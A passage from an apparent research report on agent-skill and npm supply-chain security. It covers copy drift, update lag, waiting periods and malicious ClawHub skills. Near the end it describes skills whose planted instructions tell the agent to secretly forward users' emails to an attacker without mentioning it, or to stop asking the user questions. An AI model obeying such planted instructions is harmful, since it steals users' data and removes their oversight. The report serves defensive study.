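People kept working on a larger share (60.8 percent) of the skills with no match on the registry, most of which they had probably written themselves. But the format was only about seven months old in May 2026, and some owners may have edited their copies since. The matching also misses copies that people renamed or rewrote heavily, so the true share of edited copies is probably somewhat higher.

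### What people edit

Gao and colleagues read 188 of the copies that people had changed when adopting them. Nearly half had new formatting. Many of the other edits adapted the skill to its new project. In one Android skill, for example, the adopter replaced the programming library Hilt with Koin, which the project already used.

The table compares how often skills contain certain kinds of instruction with how often adopters changed them. The middle column comes from a separate sample of 180 skills, so the comparison is only rough.

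| Instructions about | Skills that contain them | Altered copies that changed them |
|---|---|---|
| When to use the skill | 100% | 38.8% |
| Tools and scripts | 76% | 30.3% |
| Handling failure | 50% | 5.9% |
| Interacting with the user | 63% | 1.6% |
| Monitoring the task as it runs | 23% | 0.5% |

The instructions about interacting with the user include approval gates. One project-management skill, for instance, requires confirmation before the agent merges changes or deletes a branch. Only three of the 188 altered copies had changes to instructions of this kind. Extrapolating to all 2,462 copies, three-quarters of which were not altered on adoption, gives about ten, or 0.4 percent. This estimate rests on only three cases, but even a rate several times higher would be low.

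Some adopters may have read these instructions and agreed with them, while others never noticed them. Either way, the author's decision about when to ask the user still applies. Copying is as likely to preserve a careful approval gate as a careless omission.

Adopters did change some things related to security. They changed a hard constraint (a rule that requires or forbids something) in 16.5 percent of the altered copies, and setup steps or permissions in 12.8 percent. The setup changes were mostly practical, such as removing an installation step that the project didn't need.

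Gao and colleagues did not classify the later edits to copied skills, but they read the later edits to 256 skills with no match on the registry. Those edits changed the instructions about the user in 1.2 percent of these skills and the instructions about monitoring in none. People therefore seem to neglect these instructions even in skills they wrote themselves, so copying may not be the cause.

### Do edits make a copy safer?

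*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only people who changed what they copied. The team started with 67,264 public forks of six popular skill collections and removed the roughly nine in ten that had no activity after their first five minutes. They also removed changes that didn't touch an existing skill, which left 1,126 adaptations.

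At most 1.7 percent of the forks therefore contributed an adaptation. These adaptations come from a selected group of people, who cared enough to edit a skill and were willing to publish the result. A single collection, obra/superpowers, was the source of 61.6 percent of the adaptations.

| What the adaptation did | Share of 1,126 |
|---|---|
| Added text that matched a security-sensitive pattern | 18.6% |
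| Added a hard constraint | 14.6% |
| Relaxed or removed a constraint | 9.2% |
| Added a safety or security guardrail | 1.9% |

Adaptations that added a hard constraint outnumbered those that relaxed one by about 1.6 to 1. The ratio stayed about the same when Wu and colleagues gave the largest collection less weight. This is mildly encouraging, but a hard constraint need not concern security ("Always write the test first" would count). Adaptations that added a guardrail, which is meant specifically for safety or security, were rare. The category for making the agent ask for confirmation wasn't among the ten most common, so it can't have exceeded 9.2 percent.

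A Claude model assigned these labels, and two of the researchers checked 318 cases. Among the randomly selected cases, they kept about 96 percent of the model's labels and found that it had missed about 16 percent of the correct ones. The figures for constraints and guardrails may therefore be slightly low.

The 18.6 percent came from a simpler method. A program checked the lines people had added against patterns from Liu and colleagues' study of skill vulnerabilities. It found matches in 209 adaptations, and in 149 of those the text referred to passwords, keys or other sensitive files.

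A match means that somebody should review the text, not that the text is flawed. A search for references to key files could match both "upload the key file" and "never upload the key file". Wu and colleagues narrowed one rule because it matched the word "token", which in skills usually means a unit of text that a language model processes, not a password. The patterns were also designed for code, but 73 percent of the matches were in instructions or documentation.

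The 18.6 percent figure probably exaggerates how often adopters gave a skill a new ability, because a file comparison shows a changed line as one deleted line and one added line. If an adopter replaces the address in a web request with their own company's address, the new line counts as an addition, although the skill already made a web request. Seddik compared adaptations with the exact version that each person had copied and found that most of the security-sensitive lines people added had replaced content of the same kind.

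### How copies gain the ability to run commands

Destefanis and colleagues asked whether modified copies of popular skills gain abilities the originals lacked, such as running commands. Seddik later found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it.

Many skills can run commands, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports evidence of this ability in half of the skill listings examined. A mistake or a planted instruction can do more damage in a skill that runs commands than in one that only describes a writing style.

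The gain came from switching to another version of the skill. Seddik found that the edits owners made while customising their copies added and removed abilities about equally often.

Suppose a skill for writing reports begins as plain instructions, and its author later adds a script that converts the report to PDF. Someone who copied the early version and then replaces it with the new one now has a skill that can run a command they didn't write. The script may be fine, but if they read the skill only when they first copied it, they approved a version without the script.

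This complicates the usual advice to keep software up to date. The new version may contain a fix, a new ability or both, and the owner has to read the changes to find out which.

### How many copies follow their source?

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the original skills had changed since people copied them. Of the 1,295 unedited copies, 40.2 percent (about 521) had missed at least one update to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 429 of those copies had diverged from the updated original.

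Based on these counts, roughly 21 percent of copies keep up when the original changes. The original had changed in about 1,210 cases (521 + 689), and the copy matched the new version in about 260 of them (689 − 429). This estimate may be too high for security fixes, because Gao and colleagues treated two texts as matching if they were at least 99 percent similar. A copy of a long skill could lack a one-line fix and still count as a match.

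Seddik used the change histories of a much larger set of projects and found that 20.9 percent of skill copies followed a later edit of their source, which is almost the same result. Seddik's method often misidentifies the source and may have compared some copies with the wrong repository, so the agreement is reassuring.

This result required the histories. If someone updates their copy to the new version, it looks exactly like a fresh copy of that version, so a researcher who sees only the current files can't tell that the owner followed an update. Seddik calculated that looking only at current files would understate the share of copies that follow their source by a factor of 3.3.

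Seddik also examined clone groups, meaning all the repositories that held exactly the same version of a skill in a given week. Grouping repositories this way doesn't require knowing who copied from whom. A change counted as consistent if every repository in the group moved to the same next version, and only 11.1 percent of changes were consistent.

The test is strict because if ten repositories share a version and nine adopt a fix, the change counts as inconsistent, even though 90 percent of the copies are now safe. The 11.1 percent figure shows how rarely a change reaches every copy, not what share of copies it reaches.

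Seddik found that the odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times as high when one owner held all the copies, after controlling for group size, platform and content. The author of a popular skill can update every copy in their own projects, but not the copies in other people's.

### Fixes in copied code files

Programmers have copied code files between projects for much longer than they have copied skills, so there is more evidence about what later happens to those copies. Across 17,314 commits that copied files with known vulnerabilities, He and colleagues estimated that 47 to 84 percent of the copies later received a fix.

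The range is wide because they used two imperfect tests:

- **Strict:** the exact fixed file later appeared in the project. This misses a programmer who repaired the copy by hand, because the result would differ from the official version.
- **Generous:** somebody later changed the vulnerable file. This gives credit for unrelated edits, such as a corrected comment, that leave the flaw in place.

He and colleagues warn against reading either number as the rate of repair. The true rate probably lies between them.

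| How people copied the file | Commits | Strict test | Generous test | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a whole software package | 15,163 | 44.2% | 83.3% | 677 days |
| While maintaining a fork or tracking the original | 1,751 | 70.8% | 86.5% | 508 days |
| In other ways | 400 | 62.8% | 84.5% | 267 days |
| All | 17,314 | 47.3% | 83.7% | 640 days |

The delay is the time between the original fix and the change in the copy, and it covers only copies that somebody changed. People who maintain a fork expect to bring over changes from the original, which probably explains why they adopted the exact fix more often. For copied skill folders, the figures for whole packages are the closer comparison.

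Some of those programmers had copied the package because they were unhappy with the original. Of the package copies whose developers gave a reason, about 70 percent were made to work around an original that was broken, slow to change or unresponsive. Such a copy may contain the developer's own repairs, so replacing it with the official version could undo them.

The delay can be long even in well-known software. Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, included code copied from the compression library zlib, and a known flaw in that code remained for nearly nine years. The maintainers of the mapping software GDAL updated their copy of an image library three days after a fix came out, but the fix still took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 projects that depended on GDAL.

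People can also copy a flaw after its author has fixed it. In a broader sample of copied files, He and colleagues found that the newest material in a typical copy was 155 days old when somebody copied it, and in 38.5 percent of cases it was more than a year old. An old file may still be the latest version, so age alone doesn't prove that a copy was out of date. But someone who copies from an old project instead of the original can easily get a version from before the fix.

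### What happens to 1,000 flawed copies?

Suppose 1,000 projects hold a copy of a flawed skill, and its author corrects the original. The rates above give very different results.

| Rate applied | Copies fixed | Copies still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Skill copies that follow a source edit (20.9%) | 209 | 791 |
| Code files, strict test (47.3%) | 473 | 527 |
| Code files, generous test (83.7%) | 837 | 163 |

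The 11.1 percent figure counts changes to whole groups, so it doesn't belong in this table and doesn't mean that 111 of the 1,000 copies get the fix.

The gap between skills and code files may exist partly because people have had less time to change skills. Seddik's data cover the first ten months of the skill format, or about 300 days. Among code files that somebody eventually changed, half went more than 640 days before the change. Some of the 791 copies could still get the fix in their second or third year, but they would be unsafe until then.

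The two groups of changes also differ. Most edits to a skill are not security fixes, and an owner who ignores a reworded paragraph might act quickly on a warning about stolen passwords. The 20.9 percent rate is the best available figure for skills, but it could therefore be too low for security fixes, which it did not measure separately. On the other hand, every flaw in the code-file study was listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where a careful programmer could have found it. A mistake in a skill's instructions will probably never be listed in one, so the owner of a copy may not hear about it.

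The figures in all three rows hold only if the author corrects the original. If authors corrected only half of these flaws, the expected number of fixed copies in the first row would fall from 209 to about 105. Volunteers on Stack Overflow corrected far fewer than half of insecure snippets, and Jallow and colleagues found projects that lacked even the fixes volunteers had made.

A fix is even less likely to reach copies of copies. Suppose each owner checks only the repository they copied from, and 20.9 percent adopt a change at each step. A fix would then reach 209 of 1,000 direct copies, but only about 44 of 1,000 copies made from those (0.209 × 0.209 ≈ 4.4 percent). This estimate is pessimistic because some people would go back to the original.

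### Keeping track of the source

An owner can't check for a fix without knowing where the copy came from, and some adopters delete that information. In 17.6 percent of the altered copies that Gao and colleagues read, the adopter had changed details about the skill's origin or distribution, typically by removing the licence or the author's name.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) released a test version of gh skill, a command that installs skills and records where they came from. It writes the source repository, the version and a fingerprint of the folder's contents into the header of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the skill if someone later copies it into another project. The command can then compare the fingerprint with the source and offer an update.

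This solves only part of the problem, because the owner still has to run the update command. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command skips skills that the owner has pinned to one version. If somebody copied a skill by hand, the command asks which repository it came from, and the owner may not know.

The fingerprint shows that the source has changed, but not whether the change is a fix, a new script or an attack. GitHub doesn't verify the skills and recommends inspecting them before installation, but gh skill also has an option to update every skill without asking. An owner who uses that option will receive fixes sooner, along with any new commands. A newcomer who installed a skill by dragging a folder into place may never come across gh skill, because it runs in a text-based terminal.

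## Is linking to a package safer than copying it?

Most copies of an agent skill miss later fixes, partly because nothing connects a copy to its source. Programmers have long avoided this problem with packages, which are ready-made code that a project refers to by name. Such a reference can deliver either a fix or malware within a day. Past attacks suggest it is safer to refer to one exact version and move to a newer one only after it has been public for a few days.

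### How a reference turns into code

A registry stores the published versions of each package. The largest is npm, which holds JavaScript code, including the add-on nodes that people write for n8n. A project that uses the npm package flat-cache might contain this line:

```json
"dependencies": { "flat-cache": "^6.1.0" }
```

The caret accepts any version from 6.1.0 up to, but not including, 7.0.0. When someone installs the project for the first time, the installation program works through these steps:

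1. It asks the registry which versions exist and normally picks the newest one in the range.
2. It reads which other packages flat-cache needs and resolves those references in the same way, then the references of those packages, and so on.
3. It downloads everything and writes the exact versions into a lockfile, a list that later installations reuse until somebody updates it.

The packages found in step 2 are indirect dependencies. A project can have hundreds of them, and its owner may not recognise any of them. Pinning flat-cache to one version doesn't pin the packages it needs, so pinning those too requires the lockfile.

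Most references on npm use version ranges that accept new releases automatically, according to research cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Many installations are also automatic, run by servers that rebuild and test software whenever somebody changes it. In August 2026, flat-cache had about 150 million downloads a week, or almost 15,000 a minute. A new release can reach thousands of computers before anybody has looked at it, even if a small share of those installations accept it.

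### A deletion, a handover and a moved label

A link to a package can break without an attack. In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. One of the removed packages was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a text. Major projects depended on it, mostly indirectly, and installations failed around the world until npm restored it about two hours later. Copies of the 11 lines in people's own projects would have kept working.

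npm then restricted deletion, and today publishers can freely remove a release only in its first 72 hours. This rule led to one of the first waiting periods. As Tanaka and colleagues recount, the update tool Renovate added one in 2019 so that projects wouldn't adopt a release that might vanish days later. Protection from malware became the main reason only in 2025.

A package can become unsafe when it changes hands, as event-stream did in 2018. That September, its maintainer, who no longer used it, gave control to a volunteer who had offered to help. The package had nearly two million downloads a week. The volunteer made it depend on a new package, flatmap-stream, and in early October a version of flatmap-stream appeared with code to steal bitcoins from users of one wallet app. The code did nothing in other projects, and about seven weeks passed before a programmer noticed it. No password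 check would have helped, because the volunteer was authorized to publish.

Even a reference to a single version can end up pointing to different code. In March 2025, an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made step used by more than 23,000 projects in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The attacker moved the labels of its existing versions to malicious code, which printed the projects' passwords and keys into their logs. On public projects, anyone could read those logs. A security company noticed within a day, and GitHub took the code down.

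Users who had asked for "v45" were relying on a label that its publisher could move, though they probably thought they had pinned a version. Those who had specified the code by its fingerprint, a string calculated from its contents, kept the code they had chosen. npm doesn't let publishers replace the files behind a version number, so an exact version there always refers to the same files.

### Worms that publish themselves

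The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for npm keys and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. An alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), cites a count of more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November compromised almost 500 packages, according to NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025).

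That second wave reached Zapier, which says its software indirectly depended on a package from another project, AsyncAPI. Researchers first detected infected versions of that package at 3:16 UTC on 24 November. A routine update downloaded the infected code, which then published unauthorised versions of several Zapier packages. Zapier noticed at 5:50 and had removed them by 10:30.

These were packages for developers who connect other services to Zapier, not the automations that ordinary customers run. Zapier found no sign that the attackers had reached customer accounts or that any outside developer had installed the infected versions, though some automations failed to finish during the clean-up. Zapier then paused all automatic updates of the packages it uses. Wiz (2025) reported that most infected packages disappeared from npm quickly, but that about 15 malicious versions were still available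 on 27 November.

A descendant of the worm spread faster on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours. The attackers had taken over the GitHub account of the programmer behind keyv, a popular storage package:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attackers add the malware to keyv's source code |
| 09:35 | keyv's own release process publishes it as version 6.0.0 |
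| 09:38 | The worm publishes its first infected package from another victim |
| 10:17 | Somebody posts the first public warning |
| About 11:15 | npm returns users of keyv to a clean version |
| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages |

keyv had 154 million downloads a week, so about 1.5 million would normally fall in the 100 minutes for which the infected version was available. That is far more than the number of victims. The download figure covers all versions, and a project that asked for version 5 wouldn't automatically accept 6.0.0. But flat-cache 6.1.24, which the attackers released at 10:10, was within the range in the example above.

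There were far fewer confirmed infections. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the worm run in ten environments and found 453 public GitHub projects that matched its method of leaking stolen data. These are minimum figures, since no single company can see every victim.

Copying also carried some risk. The attackers put hidden settings into keyv's source code on GitHub as well. Anyone who copied the whole project while those settings were there and opened it in the code editor VS Code could have started the worm without installing a package.

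### Malicious nodes for n8n

An n8n template can depend on a community node, an add-on that someone outside n8n has published on npm. The user has to install the node before any step that uses it will run.

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Endor Labs found a node that posed as a connection to Google Ads and stole the user's credentials. Four days later, Raj and Plate (2026) added in *n8mare on auth street* that the campaign was continuing and that another malicious package was still available on npm. The Hacker News (2026) quotes their warning that community nodes run with the same access as n8n itself. These nodes can read files and receive decrypted keys while a workflow runs, so one bad node can endanger the whole installation, not just the account it claims to need.

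The problem continued after January. OSV's *MAL-2026-10774* (2026), a July entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a supposed n8n node that gave an outsider remote control of the computer it was installed on.

These packages were fakes, not hijacked versions of something people already used. A lockfile does little to protect against a fake, because it would record the malicious version. A waiting period helps only if someone finds the fake before the wait is over. The Hacker News relays the simpler advice that people who run n8n themselves turn off community nodes. A newcomer whose template needs a community node then has to give up the template or find another way to do that step.

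### Copying, updating and waiting compared

An example with invented numbers shows how the risks trade off. Suppose 1,000 businesses run an automation that depends on the same package. During the year, a thief publishes a malicious release, which the registry removes after six hours. The package also has an accidental flaw, which its author fixes 300 days before the end of the year. From then on, each business that still has the flaw faces a 0.1 percent risk of a successful attack each day.

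Some businesses automatically check for updates once a day, at a random time, and immediately install any new release. Others pin the package to one version and don't update it all year. A third group also checks daily but ignores any release less than seven days old. The table shows what would happen under each policy if all 1,000 businesses followed it.

| Policy | Businesses that install the malicious release | Businesses attacked through the old flaw |
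|---|---|---|
| Update immediately | 250 | Fewer than 1 |
| Pin and never update | 0 | About 259 |
| Wait seven days | 0 | 7 or 8 |

The 250 are the quarter of businesses whose daily check falls within the six hours. The 259 comes from a 0.1% risk each day for 300 days (1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.259). A forgotten copy is as risky as a forgotten pin, but the pin is easier to fix because it records a name and version that a program can compare with a list of known flaws.

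Waiting does better here only because of the numbers chosen. If nobody noticed the malicious release for seven weeks, as with event-stream, all 1,000 businesses would install it whether they updated immediately or waited, and only those that pinned their version would escape. If criminals attacked 10 percent of the unfixed businesses each day, more than 500 of the 1,000 would be attacked if they waited, compared with about 50 if they updated immediately.

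A waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. Someone other than the publisher has to decide which releases qualify, because otherwise a thief could call the malware a security fix. GitHub lists responsiveness to critical security patches as one benefit of the delay in Dependabot, its tool for updating packages.

### How long do malicious releases last?

Real attacks look more like the first version of the example than the second. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malware. Ten were on npm and two were on PyPI, the registry for Python code. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Santos-Grueiro then worked out what various safeguards would have stopped.

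| Safeguard | Malicious releases stopped, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Wait one day, without exceptions | 36 |
| Wait seven days, without exceptions | 40 |
| Refuse a release with a weaker origin record than an earlier one | 17 |
| Refuse releases published with a long-lived access token | 20 |

Only one release might have stayed available for more than seven days, and its removal time is unknown. Waiting one day achieved most of the benefit, and each further day also delays fixes.

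The study replays known attacks, so it can't include malware that nobody has found. It also leaves out cases like event-stream, where the publisher had legitimate control, and cases like keyv, where the attacker used the project's own release process. A short wait could stop a smaller share of these attacks. In the keyv case, a one-day wait would still have kept out the first 11 infected packages, because npm had returned all of them to safe versions by that evening.

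Waiting seven days can still help if everyone does it, because security companies scan new releases as they appear and can catch malware before anyone installs it. Likhith's company flagged the infected packages in August within minutes of each publication. But victims found some of these attacks, and malware that scanners miss might remain undiscovered for those seven days if nobody installs it. Scanners are less likely to catch malware like the bitcoin-stealing code in flatmap-stream, which stayed inactive almost everywhere.

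### What have the registries changed?

For years, projects had to opt in to a waiting period, and few did. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot, which had offered one since July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the projects, about 9 percent, had adopted it. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks a project's settings, so even experienced developers often needed a prompt.

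One other project's file used "default" instead of "default-days", the name Dependabot recognizes. The file appeared to set a four-day wait, but Dependabot ignored the line and delayed nothing.

In July 2026, GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day wait by default, as reported in SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, has waited one day by default since April, according to Robert, while npm's own program has a delay that is off by default. If no release in the requested range is old enough, pnpm accepts a newer one anyway, unless the user has set the waiting period explicitly.

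PyPI took a related step by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. Without that rule, an attacker could add malware to a release that had already passed users' waiting periods. SC Media notes that no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method.

#### Install scripts

For 16 years, npm let packages run a script on the user's computer as soon as they were installed. Some packages need these scripts for setup, but they also let malware run before anyone used the package. npm version 12, released on 8 July 2026, skips these scripts unless the project has allowed them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had warned developers a month earlier, because the change also stops some legitimate packages from building.

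Less than four weeks later, the August worm spread through this kind of script. Many developers and servers had presumably not moved to version 12 yet, so the worm is better evidence of slow upgrades than of whether the new default works. But the default doesn't stop malware that runs when a program uses the package, as in event-stream and the n8n node from July.

#### Passwords and short-lived credentials

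Registries have also made it harder to publish with a stolen password. Since January 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. On npm, some access tokens let a program publish without that second step. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that npm has begun to phase out the most sensitive uses of these tokens.

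The replacement is trusted publishing, which gives the project's automated release process a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token for a worm to find. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, banning long-lived tokens would have stopped all 20 releases published with only a stolen token but none of the 21 published from a hijacked account.

Trusted publishing also shifts the risk to the project's GitHub account. The attackers who took over keyv didn't need an npm token, because they could make the real release process publish for them. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) describes one of the trusted publishing system's own flaws, disclosed in October, which left more than 1,500 packages open to anyone who claimed the abandoned name of a GitHub project that the packages still trusted. This doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

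npm now also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until someone approves it with a second factor. This is an approval gate for publishers, and it might have stopped the first infected keyv release, since the attackers appear to have controlled only the GitHub account.

#### Signed origin records

An origin record, or provenance, is a signed statement of which project and release process produced a package. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of axios, another widely used package. The attack was revealed by the absence of the origin record that earlier versions had.

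pnpm can refuse such releases automatically. Santos-Grueiro tested this option on 1,000 popular packages and found that it blocked 16 of them. Fourteen of those failures came from one harmless release, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand to bring a security fix to an older version. The safeguard therefore blocked a real fix because it looked like a theft. Of the 4,516 public projects found to use the option, 994 had made an exception for that release.

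The check also needs an earlier record for comparison, and only 17.5 percent of the attacked packages in a larger count had one. In the replay, it caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have evaded it in 15 of those cases by adding a record of their own. The 17 included all five releases that outlasted the one-day wait, so the two safeguards together would have stopped all 41.

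By August, attackers had found a way to publish malicious packages with valid records. The infected keyv release had one because keyv's own release process had built it. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes another package whose ten malicious versions all had valid records. Unit 42 points out that a valid record shows which process produced a package, so the record is still valid if that process is running an attacker's code.

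Waiting is the best supported of these changes because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, but the evidence comes from replaying old attacks. Tanaka and colleagues say the effects of Dependabot's waiting period are still unknown. Attackers who expect a three-day wait also have a reason to write malware that stays inactive for four days.

### Should agent skills become references?

Seddik proposes that platforms distribute agent skills as versioned references instead of copies. This would address the main weakness of copying, because each user's agent could check which version it had and whether a newer one existed.

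Linking to a package can spread a malicious change faster than copying it. Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week, which leaves time for somebody to find a problem. If skills updated automatically, a malicious change to a popular one could reach its users in hours, as happened on npm. Linking is therefore much safer with exact versions and a waiting period before updates than with references that always follow the latest release.

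The wait should also restart with every change. In the case Zenity Labs described, the attackers added malware nine days after their imitation skills first appeared. A seven-day wait counted from the first appearance would have ended two days earlier, while one counted from the latest change would have started the day the malware was added.

Some of npm's safeguards don't carry over well to skills. Switching off install scripts helps because a package can often do its job without them, but an agent can't use a skill while ignoring its instructions. A platform could still require the user's approval before applying an update that adds a script or asks for more access. That would help because Seddik found that copies mostly gain the ability to run commands when their owners switch to another version.

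Waiting also works only if someone finds the malware within days. Many companies watch npm releases, mostly for suspicious code. Harmful instructions are harder to spot, so malicious skills could outlast a waiting period more often than malicious packages do. If so, a seven-day wait would stop a smaller share of them than the 40 of 41 in Santos-Grueiro's replay.

References also work poorly for the many owners who edit their copies of a skill. An automatic update would either overwrite their changes or stop and ask them to combine the two versions, which a newcomer may not know how to do. Platforms could keep the owner's changes in a separate file, so an update would replace only the author's part. The fix would then arrive, though the owner's file might still contradict the new instructions.

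## Can agent marketplaces find unsafe and malicious entries?

A waiting period for agent skills helps only if somebody finds the malicious ones before the period ends. Marketplaces now block some malware automatically, but harmful instructions written in ordinary English are harder to recognise. Malicious skills also seem to be rare on most marketplaces, so even a good scanner raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

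### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed skills from the site. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Yomtov confirmed each finding.

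The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and connections to Gmail. Their documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section included instructions to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software couldn't scan. On a Mac, the reader had to paste a command that downloaded a program for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

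Many AI tools need extra software, so a newcomer would have had little reason to suspect a fake prerequisite. *MalSkillBench* found one in 607 of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

The other six skills that Koi found worked differently. One was a weather tool that sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address. Two others contained hundreds of lines of working code for searching a prediction market and one hidden line that gave an attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

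ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills by hand and let users report others. The site began hiding any skill that three people had reported. This could stop an attack quickly, but it could also let three accounts hide a legitimate skill. On 5 February, Antiy CERT could still download 60 malicious packages from one account. The packages had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

Two days later, OpenClaw announced automatic scanning with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs (the date comes from Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*). OpenClaw described the process as follows:

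1. ClawHub calculates a fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's records.
2. If VirusTotal has no analysis of those files, ClawHub uploads them. An AI model then reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do.
3. ClawHub approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks the download, depending on the result.
4. It scans every active skill again each day.

OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because an instruction to do something harmful may not match any known virus.

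### Why the published counts differ

Reports on ClawHub give very different numbers of malicious skills, mostly because they cover different dates and different sets of skills.

| Source and date (2026) | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 (11.9%) | All 2,857 skills on the site when Koi checked |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | Packages ever uploaded, including removed ones |
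| Koi, 16 February | 824 (under 8%) | Koi's running total, when the site had over 10,700 skills |
| Bitdefender, early February | About 17% | The skills that Bitdefender had analysed |

The Bitdefender figure comes from a summary by Unit 42. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell because the marketplace grew faster.

Some published figures seem to combine counts from different dates. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report for "over 800" malicious skills, or about 20 percent of ClawHub. Those figures imply a total of about 4,000 skills, but Koi counted more than 10,700 on the site when its count of malicious skills reached 824. The 20 percent probably comes from dividing the later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

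Other counts cover security flaws rather than malware. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Snyk found critical flaws in 283 of 3,984 skills. These flaws exposed users' credentials but could have been accidental.

Two accounts uploaded 1,067 (90 percent) of the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy CERT found. ClawHub could have stopped most of the campaign by limiting how many skills a new account could publish, although the attackers might then have opened more accounts.

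### Two types of attacker

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that mostly list skills from GitHub. To separate deliberate attacks from careless code, they counted a skill as malicious only if they had seen it misbehave.

One research team used pattern searches and an AI model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills from a set of 98,380. The team ran these in isolated environments with fake keys for up to 60 seconds, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undisclosed address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16 percent of the original set.

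The true share is probably higher. The team later examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 percent were missed attacks. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the team missed about 80 attacks. Another 93.2 percent of the 413 contained code that needed some trigger and hadn't run within the 60 seconds. If all such code were malicious, about 4 percent of the 98,380 skills would be malicious, but code can stay inactive for harmless reasons.

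Most of the 157 skills fit one of two types:

- **Data Thieves (110 skills)** download and run outside code, usually to steal passwords and keys. One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a template. Each impersonated a different brand and promised that the user's credentials would never leave the computer.
- **Agent Hijackers (16 skills)** use written instructions to turn the agent against its user. One told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every email and not to mention this to the user. Another, which posed as a connection to Slack, forbade the agent to ask the user questions.

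Eight skills used both methods. The Slack skill is particularly worrying for newcomers because it removes the user's chance to object. An instruction to ask the user first is only a sentence in a file, so another skill can contradict it.

A person reading the email skill would probably notice the instruction about hidden copies, but many users never open SKILL.md. Liu and colleagues found 84 percent of the attack techniques in SKILL.md files and 8.5 percent in scripts, so a marketplace that checked only scripts would miss most of them.

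Attackers also disguise malicious skills with innocent descriptions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* found such descriptions in 82 of its 131 confirmed malicious skills. One was described as a stock analysis tool but sent the user's requests through an attacker-controlled server.

Descriptions can also mislead users of MCP servers, programs that give an agent access to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A study cited in *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 10,240 MCP servers with their code. About 13 percent of the servers could do something high-risk that their descriptions left out. These servers aren't necessarily malicious, because developers often forget to document what their software does. But one malicious skill in the study by Liu and colleagues included ready-made settings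 for an MCP server that connected the agent to the attacker's workspace.

### What can each kind of scanner see?

Marketplaces use three main kinds of automatic check, and each misses attacks that another might catch.

| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature matching | Whether files or web addresses match known threats | New malware and harmful instructions in plain English |
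| Static rules | Whether the text or code contains suspicious patterns | Whether a pattern makes sense for the skill's purpose |
| Model-based review | Whether the instructions and requested access fit the description | Malware in files that the model doesn't read |

A ClawHavoc skill could link to malware without containing any. Signature matching would therefore work only if the link was already in the scanner's database or the scanner followed it to a file it could open. A static rule could flag the command that Mac users had to paste, but it would also flag legitimate skills with similar installation commands. A model might detect that a YouTube summariser doesn't need the linked program, unless the attacker had invented a convincing reason for it.

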